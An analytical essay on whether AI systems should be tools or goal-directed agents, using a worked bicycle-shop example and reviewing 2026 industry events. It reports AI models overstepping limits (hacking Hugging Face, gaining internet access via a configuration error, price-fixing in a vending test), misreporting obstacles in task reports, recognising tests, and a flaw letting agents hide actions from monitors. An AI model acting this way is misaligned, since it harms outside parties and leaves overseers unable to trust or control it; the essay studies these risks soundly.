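| Plan | Takings | Weekends with the workshop closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | $104,000 | 2 |
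| B | $101,000 | 0 |
| C | $100,000 | 1 |

The system can drop C, because B brings in more money than C and keeps the workshop open. The choice between A and B still depends on what the workshop is worth to the owner, but if the system gives her a menu of options, she can make that choice herself before the shop has turned any customers away.

But the author of a menu has a lot of influence over the choice. Suppose the owner's own plan would bring in $95,000 and the system has one that would bring in $100,000. If the developer trains the system on the shop's actual takings, its expected score is

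*P* × 100,000 + (1 − *P*) × 95,000

where *P* is the chance that she adopts its plan. The system can raise this score by finding a better plan, but also by making its message more persuasive, perhaps by not mentioning the two weekends without repairs. The developer could instead score each plan on what it would bring in if she adopted it. *P* then drops out of the formula, and the system gains nothing by persuading her. Drexler recommends this second approach, but warns that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than sound. Customers choose their advisers too, and they may prefer the one who makes every plan sound easy.

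*Tools want to become agents*, a short post by Stuart Armstrong, raises a different problem. If someone asks a tool for the best plan her resources allow, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, or to get her to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations, which would have much the same effect.

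This is a weak prediction about most existing software. A mapping program searches only for routes, so it will never suggest that the driver let it steer. Critics in the comments under the post asked when a tool becomes an agent, and the discussion left open how far the argument extends beyond toy examples. But the argument can apply in the shop without anything sinister happening. If hourly price changes would bring in another $3,000 and the owner has no time to make them, a good adviser should recommend automating them. The tool would then be giving her the ordinary economic case for an agent. She can turn down the recommendation, provided the plan makes clear what she would be handing over.

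The indirect version already happens. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that mapping programs only display routes, but so many drivers follow them that the programs change the traffic. Each driver takes the route that looks fastest for her, and together they can make an area slower for everyone.

Even when the owner chooses the plan, she and her adviser together still push towards selling 500 bicycles, as a single agent would. This hardly matters in a clearance sale. But if the objective is something nobody has ever achieved, such as preventing all disease, any plan that works must include steps nobody has tried. People may be unable to tell whether one of those steps has terrible side effects, and then their approval gives little protection. They are somewhat safer if they also carry out the steps, because they can stop when something looks wrong.

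### One day at a time

Shah suggests limiting how far ahead the system plans. Each morning a person decides what it should do, and it plans no further than the end of that day. He thinks such a system could be extremely powerful even though it has no long-term goal.

The system will give up larger gains later for smaller ones today. Suppose the owner has ten bicycles left on a Friday. Buyers will pay $200 each now, but $260 on Saturday, when the forecast is for sun. If she tells the system to make as much money as it can today, it will sell all ten for $2,000, although waiting a day would have brought in $2,600.

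She can fix this by telling the system what an unsold bicycle will be worth at closing time. If she says $240, it chooses the number *s* to sell today that maximises

200 × *s* + 240 × (10 − *s*)

and so it sells none. If buyers offered $250 that afternoon, it would sell all ten, because she had slightly undervalued the wait. The $240 is all the system needs to know about the future. A person who sets that number well can get most of the benefit of long-range planning from a system that never looks past the evening.

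Setting the number well is difficult, though, because she has to work out what would happen over the rest of the clearance. A forecasting program could do this for her, but then a machine would again be doing much of the long-range planning. She would at least have a single number that she could look at and change if she had information the program lacked.

Spending fifteen minutes on the task each morning from the start of February to the end of March would take her about 15 hours. That is acceptable for a clearance worth $100,000, but not for one worth $2,000. OpenAI's research intern works similarly, in that people choose the research goals and it does tasks of up to a few days.

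A time limit only loosely limits how much work a system can do. A system twenty times as fast as a person can do twenty days' work in one. Shah doesn't claim the arrangement is safe, and thinks very powerful optimisation over a single day probably isn't.

### Predictions without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to remove the system's goals altogether. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate their own uncertainty.

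Suppose the owner's bicycles aren't selling, and she asks whether a 10% price cut would double her sales. The system might consider three theories:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance that the cut doubles sales if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The price is too high | 50% | 80% |
| She chose the wrong marketplace | 30% | 10% |
| It is too early in the season | 20% | 20% |

It multiplies the two numbers in each row and adds the results, which gives 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.04, or 47%. The owner then decides whether to cut the price. Forecasts like these could also help her choose an experiment, such as listing ten bicycles on a second marketplace at the same price to find out quickly whether the marketplace was the problem. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientists could use such predictions to design experiments, without training an agent to make discoveries.

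There are several proposals for keeping a question-answering AI system from developing goals. One is to reward the system in training for how well it explains its data, regardless of what happens after someone reads its answers. In theory this training has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. Another is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to make a prediction come true, for example by publishing an election forecast that changes how people vote. But such a prediction could be wrong about the real world if many people act on it, as drivers do with their route planners.

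The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms and blocking the action if the risk was too high. The owner could then let an agent plan the clearance, while she decided only how much risk to accept, such as a 1% chance of losing more than $5,000. She would no longer be making the plan, but she wouldn't be relying on the agent's own assessment of it either.

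An important weakness of the proposal, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is that anyone can turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. A careful shop owner would use it in much the same way, but she still decides the plan as long as she thinks about each answer before acting on it. If she instead writes a script that passes the answers straight to the shop's website, she has built an agent out of a system with no goals. The researchers would rely on guardrails, security and the law to prevent dangerous versions of this. Their paper describes a research plan, so it can't show how well a finished system would compete with agents.

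Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes a broader case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the main danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He wants governments to stop companies from building such systems, and developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three properties. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable but narrow, and it doesn't act by itself. Aguirre believes tools can provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

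His rule would probably allow a system that only ran bicycle clearances, since it would be autonomous but narrow. The owner could not have a general system run the clearance this month and negotiate her lease the next. She could still ask a general system for advice about the lease, as long as she did the negotiating herself.

Tools can also remain useful without being better than agents at everything. Developers have found that training a model to predict a huge fixed collection of text is an efficient way to give it broad knowledge. They can then use the same model to answer questions, or train it further to act. A firm could therefore buy predictions for some decisions and an agent for others. The division between tools and agents is less clear than it was with the first chatbots, because developers now put much more effort into training models by trial and error.

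### Does the person improve the result?

All these arrangements assume that the person's decisions are worth having. Branwen doubts this will stay true for long, because people who check a system's answers become careless as they learn to trust it, and eventually lose the skill to find mistakes. But even a reviewer who stays as careful and skilled as ever can become a liability.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the system's plans are bad. A reviewer turns a fraction *c* of the bad plans into good ones, and spoils a fraction *f* of the good ones. She increases the number of good plans only if

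*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *f*

If a person reviewing the system's plans fixes half of the bad ones and spoils a tenth of the good ones, whether she helps depends on how often the system is wrong. If 30 plans in 100 are bad, she fixes 15 and spoils seven, but if only five are bad, she fixes two or three and spoils nine or ten. She fixes more plans than she spoils only when more than about 17 in 100 are bad. That threshold rises if she becomes careless and fixes fewer bad plans.

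In advanced chess, where players may consult a computer during the game, people handed most of the play over to computers in about a decade. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match in 1998. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* recounts, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players let the computers do most of the playing and won by choosing well among the moves that different programs suggested. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in working with the machines.

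As the programs kept improving, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. That fits Drexler's division between slow strategy and fast tactics, since people have kept the work they can do without a clock running.

A human partner has especially little to add in chess, because everyone agrees what counts as winning and so the person has no knowledge of the objective that the program lacks. The shop owner knows things about her objective that an AI system may not have been told, including her promise to her cousin not to sell children's bicycles before Easter.

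*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks, combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something showed more promise, although far fewer experiments tested them.

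Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The inequality predicts this, but the experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used systems much weaker than today's, and many asked people to classify things, such as reviews as real or fake, rather than choose a plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something closer to the owner's situation. In a simulation, 248 people used a language model to complete six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The model wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the model as it carried the plan out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether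 the task ended correctly.

| Task | Plan quality without editing | Plan quality with editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with a badly flawed plan | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 10% to 13% |
| One with a very good plan | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 89% to 95% | 75% to 82% |

In the first task, the model had put two actions into one step, so it missed a transaction when it carried out the plan. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but most didn't end up with a correct result. In the second, the plan needed no changes, and editing made it worse. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. Participants who could edit also found the work more demanding and frustrating, and felt less confident in the plans.

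Many participants in every group trusted the imperfect plans, which looked plausible. Participants were sometimes more useful during execution. In one task, the plan was sound, but the model often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct it at that stage raised the share of correct results from about 5% to about 22%. A wrong itinerary may be easier to spot than a weakness in a list of steps, although most people still missed it.

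These results don't settle whether the owner should choose between plans. The participants edited a single plan, while Drexler would give her several to compare. They also worked from the researchers' descriptions of the tasks, so they had little private knowledge of what a good result would be. A person planning her own holiday might notice that the itinerary leaves no time to visit her sister. On the other hand, a newer model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so editors would have fewer mistakes to fix and more good plans they could make worse.

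### When the choice is worth keeping

Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how much each mistake costs, as well as how many plans are good or bad. Suppose only one plan in 100 is bad, but a bad plan would cost the shop $50,000. A reviewer who catches half of the bad plans saves an average of $250 per plan. If she also spoils a tenth of the good ones, at a cost of $500 each time, she loses about $50 per plan. The hour she spends on each plan costs another $60, so the shop still gains about $140 per plan. If a bad plan would cost only $5,000, she would save just $25 per plan, and the shop would do better without her.

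The calculation also shows why quick review matters so much. She needs to find the one dangerous step without rereading everything, and preferably without changing the rest. Drexler suggests that AI systems could predict what people would object to and direct their attention there. For the clearance, such a system might flag the lifetime warranty but not the wording of the adverts. She would then depend on its judgement about what to show her, so she should occasionally read a whole plan to see what it had missed.

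The case for people keeping the choice is strongest when they disagree about the aim. If a city is deciding where to put a cycle lane, one plan may be best for commuters and another for the shops that would lose parking spaces. A more intelligent system can improve both plans and forecast their effects, but it can't show that commuters matter more. Residents may also reject a good plan if nobody they elected chose it. Such decisions usually take months anyway, so a few weeks of argument over the options would lose little of the speed that machines provide.

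The bicycle shop has decisions of both kinds. Whether to close the workshop depends on what the owner wants her shop to be, and she has all of January to think about it. At four o'clock on 31 March, she has to price the last 12 bicycles, and nobody disagrees about what that price is meant to achieve. The shop closes in an hour and a mistake would cost her a few hundred dollars at most, so she can leave that decision to the system.

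## How much goal-directedness will the market choose, and is it too much?

A shop owner who keeps the decision about her workshop but lets a system price the last 12 bicycles has chosen a degree of goal-directedness. It lies somewhere between a program that only writes adverts and one that would do anything to sell. Grace expects the market as a whole to settle in a similar middle range. She thinks buyers will stop well short of the utility maximiser, though probably not as soon as would be best for everyone. Her argument rests on five premises:

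1. A system that is better at pursuing objectives is worth more to its user.
2. The closer a system comes to maximising a fixed score, the more damage it does when the score is slightly wrong.
3. Some of the damage falls on the user.
4. The user can tell, and developers sell her the level she prefers.
5. Some of the damage falls on other people, and she leaves it out of her decision.

The first four make buyers stop short of the maximum, and the fifth makes them stop too late.

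Grace takes the second premise from her opponents, who fear that a maximiser with a slightly wrong objective would be catastrophic. She replies that if they are right, a milder form of the same fault will disappoint ordinary customers, who will then want something less like a maximiser. If they are wrong, systems close to maximisers might sell well, but one of the main reasons to fear them would be gone.

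This leaves out a third possibility, that researchers might learn to make a system serve its user faithfully without making it treat anyone else better. A perfectly faithful system could still fix prices with rival shops, as Claude Opus 5 tried to do in the vending machine test. The owner would make more money because her customers paid more.

### An illustration with numbers

Let *a* be the degree of goal-directedness, from 0 for a system that only follows instructions to 1 for one that takes every opportunity to reach its objective. The formulas are invented to illustrate the argument, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars.

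The owner's benefit is 10*a* − 3*a*², so each increase in *a* helps her a little less than the last. She loses 4*a*² to refunds, mistakes and checking, and this loss grows faster as *a* rises. Other people, such as misled customers, lose 4*a*. She ignores their losses and considers only her own net benefit, 10*a* − 7*a*². This is highest when 10 − 14*a* = 0, so she chooses *a* = 0.71. The net benefit for everyone, including her, is 6*a* − 7*a*², which is highest at *a* = 0.43.

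| | *a* = 0.43 | *a* = 0.71 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain | 3.00 | 3.57 | 3.00 |
| Other people's loss | 1.71 | 2.86 | 4.00 |
| Total | 1.29 | 0.71 | −1.00 |

By going from 0.43 to 0.71, she gains about $570 and costs other people about $1,140.

Now suppose developers make the system more reliable for its user, which halves her own cost to 2*a*². She chooses *a* = 1 and gains $5,000, while other people's loss rises from $2,860 to $4,000. The total still rises, from $710 to $1,000, because her gain grows by more than their loss. But if the harm to others were 5*a*² instead of 4*a*, the same improvement would reduce the total from about $1,020 to zero.

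Similarly, a heavier car protects the people inside but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Other kinds of reliability protect both the user and other people. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to stay within the targets a security researcher has authorised. This helps the researcher avoid breaking into the wrong company's systems, which also protects that company. If better reliability also halved the harm to others in the illustration, they would lose only $2,000 even at *a* = 1.

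The fifth premise also includes only harms. Sellers rarely capture all the value of what they make. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If other people gained 5*a* from cheaper bicycles while losing 4*a* in other ways, the best level for everyone would be 0.79, and the owner's 0.71 would be too low. Grace's conclusion that the market will go too far therefore holds only if outsiders lose more than they gain. That seems plausible for a system that writes persuasive adverts, but less so for one that finds new medicines.

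Nobody seems to have good estimates of these quantities. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, a page Grace last edited in July 2024, is still a stub. Its only claim is that systems that pursue preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tools.

### Harder objectives

In their reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein think the argument works without utility maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, however it works internally. Buyers have objectives, so they obviously want such systems.

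Jenner and Treutlein think the danger of such a system depends on how hard its objective is. They accept that a weak pseudo-agent could drive a car from one place to another. But if people ask for something humanity currently can't do, a system that reliably does it must, almost by definition, find new ways to do it. They expect many of these ways to involve acquiring resources or manipulating people, and customers to keep asking for harder things.

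This would change the shape of the benefit in the illustration. A drug company might get nothing from a system below *a* = 0.8 and $20 million from one at or above that level. It would then choose at least 0.8 even if its own costs were large, because a cautious middle level would earn it nothing.

New routes to an objective aren't necessarily dangerous, though. AlphaGo found moves that no professional would have played, but they affected only the game. A drug company might similarly let a system search freely among molecules without giving it access to the company's bank account. The objection is more convincing for objectives that depend on changing what other people do, such as winning an election, because new ways of achieving them are more likely to conflict with somebody else's interests.

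A commenter on the reply also pointed out that a system is reliable only if its user can control it, and that cars have become both more powerful and safer. Carmakers made some of those improvements only after governments required them.

### Harms that buyers can't learn from

Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will turn out badly, but they doubt that people will always know. Bad results might accumulate so slowly that nobody notices, or safety methods might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with no chance to try again.

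Harm that appears slowly can mislead a buyer even about her own costs. Suppose half of the owner's losses come after March, as refunds and complaints that she never connects with the system. She acts as though her cost were 2*a*², chooses *a* = 1 and expects to gain $5,000. She actually gains $3,000, less than she would have gained at *a* = 0.71.

Systems that report badly on their own work make this more likely. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave obstacles out of their task reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A customer who relies on a model's reports, or on its developer's tests, may therefore think the model is better behaved than it is.

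Sudden faults are worse for a market than steady ones. If one fault costs each of 1,000 shops $300 a year, and another has a 1% chance each year of costing every shop $30,000 at once, their average cost is the same. Owners would soon notice the first and buy a different system. But there is a 90% chance that the second won't happen in the next ten years, and meanwhile the shops that ignored it would look better run than the ones that paid to avoid it.

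Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme failure, from a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish useful machines from ones that copy themselves too readily, the second kind takes over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero, even though no buyer wants this. The model is very abstract, but it shows how much the fourth premise matters, because prices can direct machines to good uses only if buyers can tell what they are buying.

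So far, the worst incidents of 2026 have been ones people can learn from. OpenAI's agents did real damage at Hugging Face, but people found out within days and had time to respond. That supports Grace's view for now, but it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would give a similar warning.

### Keeping up with rivals

Competition can push everyone past the level they would jointly prefer. Suppose 3*a* of the owner's benefit is business she takes from a shop across town, whose owner has the same choice to make. Each still prefers 0.71, whatever the other does. If both choose it, they take equal amounts of business from each other and each ends up with $1,430. If both chose 0.5, each would have $1,750. But an owner who chose 0.5 alone would have only $1,110, so neither wants to go first. (Their customers might be glad of the competition, since it could bring prices down.)

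Rivals can also make an objective harder to achieve. In Jenner and Treutlein's example, one political party gets a system that places adverts extremely well. The election is now harder for the other party to win, so it looks for a system that can do more.

Competition may even lead buyers of AI systems to choose objectives that leave both sides of a bargain worse off. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often gain by bargaining through a delegate who is less keen to agree than they are, and that an AI system's preferences are easier to choose than a person's. Suppose a bicycle's owner would accept $200 and a customer would pay $240. If the owner tells her system to refuse anything below $230 and the customer tells his to refuse anything above $210, the sale fails and they lose the $40 gain they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which people destroy the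 gains they were bargaining over.

### Flammable tables

Grace's argument is about what buyers want, but buyers can only choose from what developers make. Carlsmith illustrates this with tables. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that don't burn.

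The cheapest way to build capable systems might also make them goal-directed. Many useful tasks have too little data for a developer to train a separate system for each, so it may be cheaper to build one system that learns new tasks quickly. Carlsmith suggests that the best way to do that could be to train planners with a broad understanding of the world, for example in simulated environments with many agents, and then adapt them to particular jobs. A system whose designers wanted only good predictions might also learn to plan, because planning helps it predict.

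Even a small saving could lead the owner to choose a more goal-directed system, because her gain changes very little near her preferred level. In the illustration, she gains $3,570 at *a* = 0.71 and $3,330 at *a* = 0.9. If the more goal-directed system were $300 cheaper to buy, she would choose it, and other people's loss would rise from $2,860 to $3,600.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why the economy might rely less on such systems:

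- Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need much planning.
- Specialised systems can be better at a job, just as specialised factory workers can, and may need less understanding of the wider world.
- A firm might build a planner out of modules, like the chief executive made of four programs.
- The risks of goal-directed systems give developers a reason to put their effort elsewhere, as does the possibility that such systems would deserve moral concern.

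He had another reason in 2021: the AI systems of the time mostly didn't plan or understand their situation. That reason is much weaker now that companies train general models to carry out long tasks with software tools. Specialisation has also turned out differently from what one might have expected. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised product, by first building its most capable general model and then giving it extra training.

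Carlsmith says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that planning systems weren't uniquely useful, which suggests he doesn't expect cheap production alone to determine what the market chooses.

### What developers did in 2026

Several developers held systems back in 2026, which put them at some disadvantage. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave as reasons the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

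According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models had also hacked four other services. In Grace's terms, most of this damage was an external cost, yet OpenAI gave up a good deal to prevent more of it. It had private reasons too, since agents that can escape a test can also interfere with the company's own systems. It also faced outside scrutiny, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says increased for the leading AI companies after incidents of this kind. We can't tell from the company's reasons how much each pressure contributed.

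In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and having teams of agents try to break out. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

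The fate of GPT-6.1 Astra fits Grace's argument better. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), but OpenAI shelved it in late September. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). Customers care about both. Grace expects buyers to refuse the kind of model that does more by itself but can't be trusted to stay within its task, and OpenAI apparently held this one back for similar reasons before customers could decide.

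But OpenAI didn't stay at a lower level. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. This looks more like the illustration in which the owner's costs fall and she moves up again. A developer may stay at a middle level only until its engineers make the next one acceptable to customers.

OpenAI did make its models less useful to some paying customers, largely to protect outsiders. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests, and acknowledged that this made both new models worse than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it means that the people who choose ignore harm to others entirely. A company whose product helped with a major attack could expect lawsuits, new regulation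 and lost business, so it already bears some of the outsiders' losses.

### Rivalry and restraint at Anthropic

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the risk depends on every leading developer and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

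This is the problem of the two bicycle shops, with more at stake. A company that simply wanted to go faster would probably offer the same justification, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have kept its promise if its rivals had made one too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the company has replaced firm commitments with arguments that it considers reasonable.

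Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is tiny for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but holding a company to its promises also gives it a reason to promise less. The law may therefore have contributed, though Anthropic's stated reasons were about competition.

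Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "costly delays" but said that no particular safety risk had prompted the six-week postponement. Anthropic planned to use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work, so the delay was partly an investment in that work.

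Public pressure is a plausible part of the explanation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company once counted as its closest allies. Anthropic paused even though it had gone public only 11 days earlier, which might have been expected to push it towards release. Its shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that a six-week delay hardly mattered. We can't tell which from a single day's share price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

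KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wanted governments to require risk assessments and testing. His position is consistent with the collective action argument, since rules that also bound his competitors would let Anthropic slow down without falling behind.

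The companies made these decisions voluntarily, and the decisions delayed training or releases by weeks. This is good evidence that developers will sometimes accept significant delays to avoid a system that misbehaves, but weaker evidence about how much goal-directedness the market will choose, because each company kept preparing its next model.

### Making the chooser pay

If the shop owner had to pay for the harm she caused others, she would subtract their loss from her gain and choose *a* = 0.43 without anyone telling her to. Economists recommend liability for pollution and accidents for the same reason. How well liability works depends on how much of the harm she expects to pay for.

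| Arrangement | What she expects to pay | Level she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | 0.71 |
| Liability for all harm to others | 4*a* | 0.43 |
| Victims can prove only half of the harm | 2*a* | 0.57 |
| The shop can afford only a quarter of the damages | *a* | 0.64 |
| Insurance at one price for every shop | A fixed premium | 0.71 |
| Insurance priced by the level of *a* | 4*a* | 0.43 |

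The fourth row matters most for rare disasters. If a system has a small chance of causing $400,000 of harm and the shop is worth $100,000, the owner can lose only the shop. A law requiring her to buy insurance would make her pay for the rest of the risk in advance through her premium. But the insurance gives her a reason to choose a safer system only if the insurer charges more for riskier ones.

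Insurers need to know what a system is allowed to do and how often it goes wrong. Audits could provide that information and also help victims prove their cases. If victims could prove 80% of the harm instead of half, the owner would choose 0.49. Some insurers would rather not cover these risks for now. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. A business with such a policy has to pay those claims itself, which gives it a reason to be careful but may leave victims unpaid.

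The European Union already enacted a broader liability rule in 2024. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person who is harmed has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely.

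This puts the cost on the developer, which decides what its systems can do and can raise its prices to cover the expected claims. The bicycle shop's owner would bear the cost only through those prices. If she paid the same price per word whether the system wrote adverts or ran the whole clearance, she would be in the same position as the shops with the fixed premium. The developer could do better by charging more for systems with wider powers or by selling narrower ones.

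The directive also doesn't cover much of the harm that goal-directed systems caused in 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but it gives companies no claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. A customer who paid too much for a bicycle because two shops' systems had coordinated their prices couldn't use it either and would have to rely on competition law.

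Liability also wouldn't make the system itself care about strangers. A fine gives the owner a reason to choose a safer system or a narrower task, but she can't perfectly pass that reason on to software whose aims she doesn't fully understand. Hadfield and Koh leave open what kinds of legal infrastructure would make AI agents behave well.

Some economists therefore recommend testing as well as liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), analyse developers who are unsure what harm their algorithms will do to others and can't pay for all of it. They find that mandatory testing alone isn't enough, because a developer that discovers a harm may still release the algorithm. When tests are cheap, combining them with liability comes close to the best outcome for society. But testing AI agents can be expensive, and the results can be less informative when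 a model detects that it is being tested.
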